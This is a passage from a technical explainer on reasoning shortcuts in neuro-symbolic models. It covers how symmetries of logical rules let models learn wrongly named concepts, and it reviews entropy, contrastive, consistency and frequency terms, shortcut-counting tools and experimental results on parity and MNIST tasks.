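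A statistician can accept this because they name each skill after fitting the model, for example calling the second skill "fractions" after looking at which questions depend on it. But in a neuro-symbolic model, the rule for an ambulance already refers to `red_light` before training, and the model will apply that rule to whatever activates the `red_light` output.

Neuro-symbolic researchers have sometimes renamed concepts after training too, by comparing the model's outputs with annotated examples. The JAIR overview warns that this works only if the model has recovered the true concepts up to a permutation and an invertible change of each one. Reconstruction alone doesn't ensure that. Renaming the bits and their values can repair only 23 of the 575 shortcuts it leaves in three-bit parity. The other 552 mix the bits, so repairing them requires renaming each three-bit vector as a whole.

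Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that unsupervised learning can work in practice, because a suitable bias in the network or the data may favour the real factors over mixtures of them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats this point. Such a bias doesn't help match names to factors, however, because swapping two output labels leaves a network exactly as complex as before.

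### Entropy, confidence and smoothing

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Let p̄(c) be the average of f(c | x) over a batch of inputs. Its entropy in bits is

H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c), summed over all concept vectors c.

Maximising this joint entropy discourages a model from using only a few of the available concept vectors. Relabelling with σ reassigns the probabilities among the vectors, which only reorders the terms of the sum. Every one-to-one relabelling therefore leaves the joint entropy unchanged, on any data.

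Many systems use a cheaper version that looks at each concept separately. With k concepts, where concept i has m_i possible values and the average distribution p̄_i, the loss in the NeurIPS paper by Marconato and colleagues is

1 − (1/k) Σ H(p̄_i) / log₂ m_i, summed over the concepts i.

The entropy penalty is zero only when every value of every concept is equally frequent. This can conflict badly with the real task, as the driving example shows. Suppose half of all scenes have no hazard, 30% have only a red light, 15% only a pedestrian and 5% both. Every model in the table stops and goes correctly.

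| How the model reads the hazards | Joint entropy (bits) | Average entropy per concept (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| "Pedestrian" and "red light" swapped | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| "Red light only" exchanged with "both" | 1.65 | 0.96 |
| Every hazard as "red light only" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Every hazard as "both" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hazards spread evenly over the three hazard vectors | 1.79 | 0.92 |

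Joint entropy penalises both collapses. But the last model scores better than the intended one, because real hazards aren't evenly distributed. A flexible extractor can reach this score by splitting scenes according to something irrelevant, such as image brightness.

The per-concept entropy does even worse here, because its loss is lowest for a collapsed model. A model that reports both hazards whenever it detects either one gives each concept a frequency of exactly one half, so its loss is zero.

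The per-concept version can also distinguish between one-to-one relabellings. Flipping the values of a concept changes a frequency of 0.35 to 0.65, which has the same entropy. Swapping the two concepts changes only the order in which their entropies enter the average. But exchanging "red light only" with "both" mixes the concepts. The "pedestrian" output is then active when there is exactly one hazard, which happens in 45% of scenes, whereas pedestrians are present in 20%. The average entropy rises from 0.83 to 0.96, so training would favour the wrong model.

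With other frequencies, the entropy term might favour the intended model, but only by luck, since nothing connects correct meanings with even frequencies. If all four situations were equally common, every one-to-one relabelling would have the maximum entropy, so the term would not favour any of them.

Another kind of entropy term favours confident outputs on each input by minimising the average of −Σ f(c | x) log₂ f(c | x). This removes mixtures, because an extractor that splits its probability evenly between two readings has a loss of one bit on each input. But a swapped extractor that is certain has a loss of zero, just like the intended one. Some methods maximise the entropy of the batch and minimise the entropy of each input together. The difference between the two is the mutual information between input and concepts, which measures how much the output reveals about the input. It is also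 unchanged by any one-to-one relabelling, such as flipping a bit.

Smoothing, the limit on confidence discussed earlier, has the opposite effect and still allows the swap. One way to apply it is to divide all the extractor's activations by a constant, called a temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Marconato and colleagues add in the JAIR overview that smoothing rules out fully confident shortcuts but not mixtures. It also conflicts with reconstruction, which needs informative concepts, so a model can't fully satisfy both.

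Of reconstruction, entropy maximisation, smoothing and contrastive learning, the overview credits only reconstruction with a guarantee that it lowers the number of deterministic shortcuts.

### Agreement between views and between models

A common way to train image networks is to alter an image slightly, for example by shifting or rotating it, and to require the same output for both versions. For concepts, the simplest measure of agreement is the probability that two independent draws from the extractor's outputs coincide:

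s(x, x′) = Σ f(c | x) f(c | x′), summed over all concept vectors c.

The value of s depends only on whether two codes are equal, so no one-to-one relabelling changes it.

Agreement alone rules out little. If the alteration preserves the true concepts, any model whose output depends only on those concepts gives the same output for both versions. This holds for all 256 ways of mapping pairs of bits to pairs of bits, including the one that sends every pair to (0, 0). Agreement does rule out dependence on irrelevant details that the alterations change. For example, if the alterations include changes in stroke width, it penalises an extractor that reads thin 0s correctly and thick 0s as 1s.

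Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, makes the same point about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by matching the representations of different views. A requirement that the outputs be uncorrelated and have equal variance prevents collapse. When two views both fully determine the same underlying state, every function of the state that meets this requirement has the lowest possible loss. With 60 states and eight outputs, the set of best solutions has 436 dimensions, while rotations of a single solution account for only 28. Li adds that fixing the order and signs of the outputs requires information about what each output means and known values to anchor it, and the JEPA objective supplies neither.

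Contrastive learning adds a second requirement: different images must get different codes. The standard loss, InfoNCE, is

−ln [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(x, x_j)/τ) ].

Here x⁺ is the altered copy of x, the sum runs over x⁺ and the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant. If x⁺ shows the same bits as x, three other images show the three other pairs of bits, and τ = 0.1, the intended and flipped extractors have the same loss, about 0.0001. A collapsed extractor that gives x the same code as one of the other three images has a loss of about 0.69.

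The JAIR overview describes contrastive learning as similar in effect to reconstruction and easier to train, but without formal guarantees. Unlike the batch above, real batches often contain several images showing the same concepts, and the loss penalises even the intended extractor for giving them the same code. Altering an image can also change the concept it shows. For example, a 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and the model then learns to give both the same code.

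Some versions compare codes by distance instead of equality, for instance by counting the bits in which they differ. Reordering or flipping bits preserves these distances, so in three-bit parity 24 of the 576 groundings still have equal losses. The other 552 change some distances, so their losses may differ. Whether comparing distances favours the intended grounding depends on whether similar-looking images have similar concepts.

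A term can also require two separately trained models to agree. If each must solve XOR with a shared extractor, each can read the bits correctly or flipped, which gives four possible pairs. The requirement excludes the two pairs in which only one model is flipped, but it can't distinguish the pair in which both are correct from the pair in which both are flipped.

Disagreement between accurate models still shows that the task permits at least one shortcut. The JAIR overview suggests training several models to high accuracy and checking whether their concepts match. If five independent XOR models are each equally likely to learn either reading, the chance that all five agree is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. Agreement doesn't show that the models are right, since they may, for example, all have started from the same pretrained network.

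*More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) studies a looser comparison, in which two systems respond to the same stimuli but nobody knows which responses correspond. The usual method is to find the matching that best preserves the dissimilarities between stimuli. If two colours in the first system have the same distances to all the other colours, swapping them changes no dissimilarity, so both matchings fit equally well. The paper proves the same for every relabelling that preserves the dissimilarities, whatever the sample size or search method.

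### Logical consistency

Another kind of consistency term checks outputs against a logical constraint. A common form is the semantic loss,

−ln Σ f(c | x), summed over the concept vectors c that the constraint allows.

The loss is zero when the extractor puts all its probability on allowed vectors. Computing it now requires knowing which vectors the constraint allows, as well as the tokens. A relabelling leaves the loss unchanged for every extractor if and only if it maps every allowed vector to an allowed vector.

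Many natural constraints permit such relabellings. In the driving dataset BDD-OIA, the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle. Both "clear, no obstacle" and "not clear, obstacle" satisfy this constraint, so a model that swaps them does too. The constraint ensures that the two outputs are opposites, but the driving labels have to determine which is which. Contrast-consistent search, a label-free method for language models, relies on a similar constraint between a statement and its negation.

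Takemura and colleagues give a small numerical example. Four outputs must take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, each once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, but only one is intended. There are eight because either pair of outputs can take the values 0 and 3, and the values within each pair can go in either order.

Logical consistency can exclude a swap if the constraint treats the two concepts differently. The JAIR overview suggests adding the rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. In a scene with a green light and a pedestrian, the swapped model reports a green light and a red light, which the new rule forbids. The swap is then no longer a symmetry, but excluding it this way requires such scenes in the training data.

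### Known frequencies

The main exception among label-free terms is one that compares the model's outputs with known frequencies. Suppose that 70% of the bits in the XOR data are 0s and the engineers know this. If q is the share of 0s in the model's output, they can add the penalty

0.7 ln(0.7/q) + 0.3 ln(0.3/(1 − q)),

which is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The intended extractor has q = 0.7 and a penalty of zero. The flipped extractor has q = 0.3 and a penalty of 0.4 × ln(7/3), or about 0.34. The tie is gone, although nobody has labelled a single image. A modest amount of data is enough: in a random sample of 100 bits, the standard error of q is less than five percentage points, so 70% and 30% are easy to tell apart.

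The engineers must get the share of 0s from somewhere other than the training data. If the two bits are independent and a share q of them are 0s, the XOR is 1 in a share 2q(1 − q) of cases. In the training labels this share is 42%, and 2q(1 − q) = 0.42 has two solutions, q = 0.7 and q = 0.3. The engineers can therefore infer from the task labels that one value makes up 70% of the bits, and can use a trained model to identify which images have that value, but they can't infer from either that the value is 0. Like a concept label, that fact is information about what the names mean, but it covers the whole dataset at once.

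Maximising the entropy of a bit also matches a frequency, with a target of one half for each value. This is the only target that stays the same when the bit flips, so entropy terms can't exclude the flip.

Knowing the true frequency helps more the further it is from one half. If 55% of the bits were 0s, the penalty for the flip would be only 0.02. Known frequencies also can't distinguish concepts that are equally common. In the driving example, pedestrians appear in 20% of scenes and red lights in 35%, so a model that swapped them would not match these frequencies. If both appeared in 20%, the swapped model would match.

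The same principle applies to continuous representations. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) examines when the distances between points and the distribution of the data determine a unique match between two sets of representations. If the data are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation preserves the distances and the distribution, so there are infinitely many matches. Concentrating the data around one point rules out some rotations, and a mixture of three suitable clusters rules out the rest. Such a match can name a model's concepts only if the concepts in the other set already have names.

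## Which rules have symmetries, and how to find them

A relabelling that preserves every answer matters only if the network can carry it out. A network that reads each image separately can carry out far fewer relabellings than one that sees the whole input at once, so the number of shortcuts can differ greatly between the two even with the same rules and data. In one example below, the network that sees the whole input has 65,535 shortcuts and the one that reads each image separately has none.

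### Parity

The parity of n bits is their XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. Suppose each bit has its own image and the training data contain every combination of bits.

For n-bit parity, as for two-bit XOR, the only possible shortcut for a shared extractor is to flip every bit. Flipping one bit reverses the parity, so flipping all n bits reverses it n times, and the reversals cancel only if n is even. With three bits, for example, (0, 1, 1) has parity 0, but its flipped copy (1, 0, 0) has parity 1. Training on three-bit parity therefore rules out the flip, which training on two-bit XOR can't do.

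If each position has its own extractor, some extractors can flip their bits while others don't. Each must use its image, because the answer depends on every bit, but any even number of them can flip. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations contain an even number of flips, which leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ groundings.

A single unrestricted network that sees all the images can map any concept vector to any vector with the same parity. Each parity has 2ⁿ⁻¹ vectors, so the counting formula gives (2ⁿ⁻¹)^(2ⁿ) maps. The counts in the table include the intended grounding.

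| Network | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared extractor | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate extractors | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One unrestricted network, one-to-one maps | 4 | 576 | about 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| One unrestricted network, all maps | 16 | 65,536 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

For three bits, sharing the extractor removes every shortcut, including the 575 that perfect reconstruction leaves in place. But engineers can share an extractor only if the input comes in separate parts of the same kind. Handwritten digits do, but a dashcam frame shows different kinds of things, such as a pedestrian and a traffic light, in one picture.

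### Addition

As shown earlier, ordinary addition of two digits has no shortcut for a shared extractor when the data are exhaustive. Separate extractors have none either. Suppose the left one reads a as g(a) and the right one reads b as h(b). If every sum is correct, then g(a) + h(b) = a + b, and so

g(a) − a = b − h(b) for all digits a and b.

The left side doesn't depend on b and the right side doesn't depend on a, so both equal a constant k, and the left extractor adds k to every digit. If k were 1, it would map 9 to 10, which is not a digit. If k were −1, it would map 0 to −1. Larger shifts fail in the same way, so k is 0. A network that takes both images together is less constrained, because it can swap the digits in every pair, for example by outputting (5, 4) for a 4 and a 5.

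Now suppose that the task label is only the last digit of the sum, which is addition modulo 10. Here 0 follows 9, so shifting a digit always gives another digit. A shared extractor can then add 5 to every digit and still predict the correct label. For example, it reads 7 and 8 as 2 and 3. The true sum, 15, and the model's sum, 5, have the same last digit, because the two shifts together add 10, which doesn't change the last digit.

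A shift of 5 is the only shortcut possible for a shared extractor here. Two images of the digit d have the answer 2d modulo 10, and only d and d + 5 give that answer when doubled, so the model must read each digit either correctly or with a shift of 5. It can't mix the two, because the sum for a pair with one shifted digit would be off by 5. Separate extractors have ten groundings, since the left one can add any k if the right one subtracts it. With k = 3, for example, the model reads 7 and 8 as 0 and 5. One unrestricted network has 10¹⁰⁰ answer-preserving maps, because it can map each of the 100 digit pairs to any of the ten pairs with the same answer.

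A model with the shift of 5 would have perfect accuracy on its original task, but it would make errors if someone reused its digits for ordinary addition. It would compute 2 + 3 as 15, because it reads the digits as 7 and 8. Half of its sums would still be right, because when one digit is below 5 and the other is not, the model reads the first as 5 too high and the second as 5 too low, and the errors cancel.

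Parity is addition modulo 2, so one formula covers both tasks. Take n images, each showing a number from 0 to m − 1, and let the label be their sum modulo m. A shared extractor can add s to every number without changing the label if ns is a multiple of m. The number of such shifts, counting s = 0, is the greatest common divisor of n and m. Modulo 10, two digits allow two shifts and three digits allow only s = 0, so a third digit would remove the shortcut. Separate extractors always have mⁿ⁻¹ groundings.

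### A test for shared extractors

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues present a condition that Wang, Tsamoura and Roth introduced in 2023, which is quick to check. Suppose that the input has k parts and that one shared extractor reads them all. The rules are k-unambiguous if

β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

In other words, when all the parts show the same concept, the answer reveals which concept it is.

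| Rule | Answers when all parts are equal | k-unambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 0 for 0s, 0 for 1s | No |
| XOR of three bits | 0 for 0s, 1 for 1s | Yes |
| Sum of two digits | 0, 2, 4, …, 18 | Yes |
| Last digit of the sum | 4 for 2s, 4 for 7s | No |
| First digit minus second | always 0 | No |

If the condition holds, a low error rate on the labels forces a low error rate on the concepts. To see why, suppose the images in each example are drawn independently from one collection, and a share p of all images show c but the model reads them as c′. Then in a share pᵏ of the examples, all k images have this error, and the model wrongly gives β(c′, …, c′) instead of β(c, …, c). The label error is therefore at least pᵏ, so p is at most the k-th root of the label error. With two digits and a label error of 1%, any particular confusion can affect at most 10% of images. Lowering that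 limit to 1% requires a label error of 0.01%.

The root also slows learning. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the number of examples that guarantees a concept error below ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies that number by about four for two digits and about eight for three.

If the condition fails, a model can be wrong about every concept without making any label errors, but this may require an unhelpful mix of images. For example, the table lists subtraction as ambiguous, but with exhaustive data it has no shortcut for a shared extractor, by the same argument as for addition. If every image showed a 4, however, every difference would be 0, and the model could read all the images as 7s. Addition would exclude this, because two 4s make 8 and no other pair of equal digits does. So k-unambiguity guarantees that the concepts are learnable for any mix of images,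 but the concepts of a rule that lacks it may still be learnable for some mixes.

The toy task with only the examples 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 has shortcuts even though addition passes the test. The argument relies on pairs of equal digits, which never appear in this task because its images are not drawn independently.

### Rules as constraints on a mapping

Takemura and colleagues use a mapping φ to assign a concept to each output of a network, which might have one output for each kind of digit image. The training examples and the rules constrain φ. A task is free of shortcuts if the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies all the constraints. Most of their theory covers only mappings that use each concept exactly once.

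Their four-output example, in which the outer pair and the middle pair must each add up to 3, has the intended mapping (0, 1, 2, 3). Takemura and colleagues list all eight valid mappings:

(0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 1, 3), (1, 0, 3, 2), (1, 3, 0, 2),
(2, 0, 3, 1), (2, 3, 0, 1), (3, 1, 2, 0), (3, 2, 1, 0).

A natural first check is to swap two values in the intended mapping. Swapping 1 and 2 gives (0, 2, 1, 3), which is also valid, so this task has a shortcut. Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2, 3), which is invalid because 1 + 3 = 4. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints discriminative if no swap of two values turns a valid mapping into another valid one.

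Every task without shortcuts has this discrimination property, because any swap turns the only valid mapping into a different, invalid one. The converse is false, as a second example with three outputs shows. Each value after the first must be one more than the previous value, modulo 3, so the valid mappings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping 0 and 1 in the intended mapping (0, 1, 2) gives (1, 0, 2), in which the second value is one less than the first. The other swaps also fail because they turn a rising sequence into a falling one. But adding 1 or 2 to every value modulo 3 gives another valid mapping, so the task has two shortcuts that a search for swaps would miss.

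Even in the four-output example, only two of the seven shortcuts differ from the intended mapping by a single swap. Three others, such as (1, 0, 3, 2), make two swaps, and the remaining two cycle all four values.

Constraints that link all the outputs together don't always determine the mapping. In the four-output example, no constraint connects the outer pair to the middle pair, but in the modulo-3 example the constraints connect all the outputs and shortcuts still remain. Linking all the outputs isn't always necessary either. The MNIST-Half task uses the digits 0 to 4 and only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Nothing connects 0 and 1 to the other digits, yet only one mapping that uses each digit once is valid. Takemura and colleagues leave open which general conditions on the constraints would be sufficient to determine the mapping.

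### The difficulty of checking and counting

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. Here, a single shortcut proves a "no", and a computer can verify it by checking the constraints. A "yes" has no such obvious proof, because it is a claim about every possible mapping. "Complete" means that every problem in coNP can be translated into this one, so a method that was fast on all tasks would also be fast on all of those problems, which would imply P = NP.

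The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. For each formula, Takemura and colleagues construct a task whose shortcuts correspond one to one to the assignments that make the formula true. So the task has no shortcuts exactly when no assignment makes the formula true.

The same construction shows that counting shortcuts is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, where each solution is quick to verify. Counting shortcuts is at least as hard as checking whether any exist, because none exist exactly when the count is zero.

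These are worst-case results, and people rarely write rules as complicated as the ones in the proofs. But the results do suggest that no general formula is likely to replace a search.

### Concepts with different sets of values

In the modulo-3 example, the rotation applies the same change to all three outputs. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry this way, as one permutation of one set of values, applied everywhere. Xu objects that this definition doesn't fit many of the benchmarks Takemura and colleagues used to test their method. In CLE4EVR, for instance, the input shows two rendered objects, each with one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. No single permutation can act on both colours and shapes.

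An engineer could force the definition to fit by numbering each attribute's values by their order in a configuration file. Xu tried this on the default rule, which asks whether the two objects match in colour, shape and material. Size doesn't affect the rule, and 12 combinations of the other attributes satisfy it. Under this forced definition, the rule has one symmetry besides the identity, which exchanges red with blue, rubber with metal and cube with star, all at once. As a result, 60 of the 66 pairs of combinations (91%) appear unrelated. Listing the shapes in another order can change which two the symmetry exchanges, although the rule is the same.

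Xu's alternative gives each position its own permutation of its own values. The matching rule then has 24 symmetries, because there are two ways to permute the colours, six for the shapes and two for the materials, with the same change made to both objects. These symmetries can turn any of the 12 combinations into any other, so no pair remains unexplained. Xu objects that the definition used by Takemura and colleagues needs a translation step before it applies to such data, and that the result depends on the translation. Xu doesn't dispute their published shortcut counts.

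An intermediate version requires the same permutation for all positions of the same type, such as the colours of both objects. Xu notes that this version describes a network shared across those positions, while independent permutations describe separate networks. Three-bit parity has one symmetry with a shared permutation and four with independent permutations, as in the table above.

### When symmetries explain every alternative

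Xu then asks, for each answer separately, whether symmetries account for all the concept vectors that produce it. A pair of vectors is "unexplained" if no position-by-position relabelling turns one into the other while leaving the set of vectors for that answer unchanged. Such pairs matter because a model can also misread a single input without misreading others in the same way. For example, it might read one untidy 4 and 5 as 3 and 6 and still get the correct sum, 9.

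For yes-or-no concepts, Xu gives a complete answer. The only way to permute two values is to flip them, so a symmetry is a list of positions to flip. Applying two symmetries in a row gives another, so the lists form a set closed under XOR. Symmetries explain every alternative exactly when the vectors for the answer form an affine coset, which is a set of vectors closed under XOR with the same fixed positions flipped in every member.

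The vectors with XOR 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 0). They form an affine coset, because flipping the second bit of (0, 0) and (1, 1) produces them, and those two are closed under XOR. The four three-bit vectors with even parity are already closed under XOR, so they form one too. The driving rule gives "stop" for three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where the first bit is the red light and the second is the pedestrian. The size of an affine coset is always a power of two, so these three can't form one. Flipping either bit, or both, also moves at least one of them out of the set. For instance, flipping both bits turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which means "go".

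With yes-or-no concepts, the unexplained share also follows from a formula. If an answer has N vectors and G symmetries, then

unexplained share of pairs = 1 − (G − 1)/(N − 1).

Each vector has N − 1 alternatives, and the symmetries other than the identity map it to G − 1 of them. For "stop" in the simple driving rule, N is 3 and G is 1, so symmetries explain none of the pairs.

Xu's measurements on larger rules vary widely. The table gives some of them, along with symmetry counts derived from the definition for the two arithmetic rules.

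| Rule and answer | Concept vectors | Symmetries | Unexplained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects match (CLE4EVR) | 12 | 24 | 0% |
| Two digits add up to 9 | 10 | 3,628,800 | 0% |
| Two digits multiply to 0 | 19 | about 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 57.9% |
| Exactly one matching pair (Kandinsky) | 162 | 36 | 82.0% |
| Stop, with no turn allowed (BDD-OIA) | 812,250 | 2 | 99.9999% |

In multiplication, the special value 0 limits what symmetries can explain. Of the 19 pairs with product 0, ten have 0 as the first digit, while every other first digit occurs only once. A relabelling that leaves this set of pairs unchanged must preserve these frequencies, so it can't rename 0. It can turn 0 × 3 into 0 × 7, but not into 3 × 0. Xu later trained models on this task, and the models' shortcuts all occurred at the product 0.

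In BDD-OIA, the only symmetry apart from the identity flips a concept called `follow`. The rule for driving forward includes `follow`, but Xu found that its value makes no difference once the other conditions for driving hold. The task labels therefore contain no information about `follow`, even with unlimited data. Its irrelevance is hard to notice from the text of the rules, and Xu shows that detecting such irrelevant concepts is coNP-complete when the rules are given as a compact logical circuit.

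### Shortcuts without a symmetry

Xu's symmetries change values but not positions, so they exclude the exchange of "pedestrian" and "red light". The broader definition used for the proof above allows any one-to-one relabelling of whole concept vectors, so it includes that exchange. The difference matters in the Kandinsky benchmark, where each input contains three objects. The rule holds when exactly one pair matches in both shape and colour and the third object differs in shape. When Xu also allowed the objects to swap positions, the number of symmetries rose from 36 to 216 and the unexplained share fell from 82.0% to 44.7%. Whether a network can make such exchanges depends on whether it processes the objects in a fixed order.

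Some shortcuts, such as collapses, are not symmetries under any definition. With exhaustive data, however, a collapse can occur only if a symmetry also exists. Suppose a shared extractor maps both c and c′ to d and the model still answers every input correctly. Replacing c by c′ anywhere in an input doesn't change the model's output, so it can't change the correct answer either. This makes c and c′ interchangeable under the rules, and swapping them is a symmetry that the same kind of network can learn. The same argument holds for separate extractors and for an unrestricted network. So if the data are exhaustive and the rules have no symmetry that the network can carry out, the task has no deterministic shortcuts.

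This guarantee can fail when the data are incomplete. Addition has no symmetry that a shared extractor could use, but MNIST-Half, which includes only four sums, has two shortcuts. One reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. The other reads them as 4, 1 and 2, which gives 4 + 1 = 5 and 4 + 2 = 6. Both read 0 and 1 correctly, so the second reads both 1 and 3 as 1. Checking only for symmetries of addition would miss both shortcuts.

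### Checking a task before training

Two tools search for all kinds of shortcuts, including those without a symmetry. Both need only the rules and the combinations of concepts in the training data, so engineers can use them before training a model.

The first, countrss, estimates how many shortcuts a task has. It is part of rsbench, a benchmark suite that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024. Counting by hand soon becomes impossible, because k yes-or-no concepts have (2ᵏ)^(2ᵏ) possible remappings, which is already about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for four concepts. As Marconato and colleagues explain, countrss represents each remapping as a table of 0s and 1s. The rows are the true concepts, the columns are the learned ones, and a 1 means that the model reads the row's concept as the column's. For XOR with a shared extractor, the table has two rows and two columns, and the flip is

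| | Read as 0 | Read as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 0 | 1 |
| True 1 | 1 | 0 |

The program then writes a logical formula that is true exactly for the tables that preserve all the training answers. ApproxMC, a standard solver, estimates how many tables satisfy the formula, and with high probability the estimate is within a chosen margin of the true count. To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that each learned concept depends on only one true concept. It can therefore detect a swap of "pedestrian" and "red light", but it doesn't count maps that mix several concepts, such as most of the 576 one-to-one maps for three-bit parity.

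The second tool, by Takemura and colleagues, determines whether any shortcut exists. It uses answer set programming, a language in which the user describes the conditions on a solution and a solver finds everything that meets them. The procedure has three steps:

1. Check that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints. If it doesn't, the rules or the data contain a mistake.
2. Exclude the intended mapping from the search.
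3. Ask the solver for any other mapping that satisfies the constraints.

If the solver finds nothing, the task has no shortcut among the mappings it searched. Otherwise, the solver returns the shortcuts, so the engineer can see which concepts a model could confuse. Takemura and colleagues ran the procedure on eight rsbench tasks, once allowing any mapping and once allowing only mappings that use each concept exactly once. Each search took about half a second or less and stopped after 10,000 mappings.

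| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky, simplified | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

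The last column applies only if something prevents the model from collapsing concepts. Perfect reconstruction would prevent this in MNIST-Half, leaving only the intended mapping, but it would change nothing in MNIST-XOR.

The large counts in the lower half of the table are less informative because, for those four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight artificial examples instead of the full training data. More examples can only remove mappings, so a count of zero on a few examples would also hold for the full dataset, whereas a high count might fall. CLE4EVR and Kandinsky also had to be translated into a single set of values, the step Xu criticises.

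A result from either tool is valid only for the kind of network the tool assumes. For example, a search over mappings of single digits correctly finds no shortcut in exhaustive addition, but if an engineer then trains one network on both images together, the model could still report the digits in the wrong order.

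## Which shortcuts trained models learn

Counting the shortcuts a task allows doesn't show how often models learn them. Experiments since 2023 have produced both one-to-one shortcuts and collapses, but most of the failures researchers describe in detail are collapses. When the rules, data and architecture together leave no shortcut, some methods learn the intended concepts almost perfectly, while others still fail.

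### The first parity experiment

In their March 2023 note, Marconato and colleagues tested their counts on three-bit parity. A small network received the three true bits, not images, and output probabilities for three concept bits, from which DeepProbLog computed the parity. A second network was meant to recover the true bits from the concepts. The first network could have solved the task with the intended concepts by copying its input.

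When trained on the answers alone, the model reached the best possible loss but learned the wrong concepts. The same happened when the reconstruction term was added, even though the model then also reconstructed its input. Reconstruction rules out collapses here, so this second model had permuted the eight bit vectors.

The experiment shows that gradient descent can reach a permuted solution, but not how often it does. A single failure is unsurprising given the bound of 1 in 24 for this type of network.

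### XOR and addition with complete data

Later in 2023, in their NeurIPS paper, Marconato and colleagues trained many more models and compared three methods: DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks (which use fuzzy logic), and a semantic-loss model, in which a small extra network predicts the answer and a penalty discourages rule violations. For three-bit XOR, the networks again received the true bits. For MNIST-Addition, one network read both images side by side. In both tasks, the training data covered every combination of concepts.

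For each method, models were trained from different random seeds until 30 had a likelihood of at least 0.95, and then the number that had learned a shortcut was counted. The test was repeated with a restricted extractor.

| Task and extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR, unrestricted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| XOR, restricted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST-Addition, unrestricted | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
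| MNIST-Addition, restricted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 82.9% can't come from exactly 30 models, since 25 out of 30 would be 83.3%. It would fit 29 out of 35.

The paper calls the restriction "disentanglement" and defines it as each learned concept depending only on its own true concept. The restricted models met a stricter condition because they used a shared extractor. For XOR, this was a single linear unit, with one weight and one bias, applied to each bit. For addition, it was one network applied to each image separately. Three separate extractors for XOR would also satisfy the definition but would leave three shortcuts. A shared extractor removes them because it would have to flip all three bits together, which changes the parity.

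The XOR result agrees with the bound of 1 in 24 but hardly tests it. Even if each model had the maximum 1 in 24 chance of learning the intended concepts, there would be about a 28% chance that none of 30 models learned them.

For addition, the bound helps identify the type of shortcut. The unrestricted network has ten outputs for each digit, and swapping the two groups reverses the order of the reported digits. A model that starts from random weights is therefore as likely to learn the reversed order as the correct one. Only one DeepProbLog model in 30 learned the intended digits, so the exact reversal probably accounts for only about one more. The others must have learned something else, such as reading a 4 and a 5 as 3 and 6. Marconato and colleagues compare the unrestricted models to later ones that collapsed, mapping all the concept vectors behind an answer to a single vector.

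### Even and odd digits

MNIST-EvenOdd has gaps in its training data. It contains only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, which make up eight sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

No sum combines an even digit with an odd one, so the even and odd digits can be solved separately. For a shared extractor, each group has six exact solutions, which gives 36 combinations. One is the correct labeling and the other 35 are shortcuts. The only one-to-one shortcut adds 5 to every digit below 5 and subtracts 5 from the others. It preserves the training sums because each one pairs a digit below 5 with a digit of 5 or more, so the two changes cancel. It isn't a symmetry of addition in general, since it would turn 1 + 2 into 6 + 7.

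| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one shortcut | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Collapse to 3, 5 and 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Collapse to 2, 4 and 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

For each combination of method and remedy, Marconato and colleagues trained ten models with a shared extractor. They measured quality with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. The next table gives the average F1 for the concepts. The concept labels covered only the digits 4 and 9.

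| Added to the task loss | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
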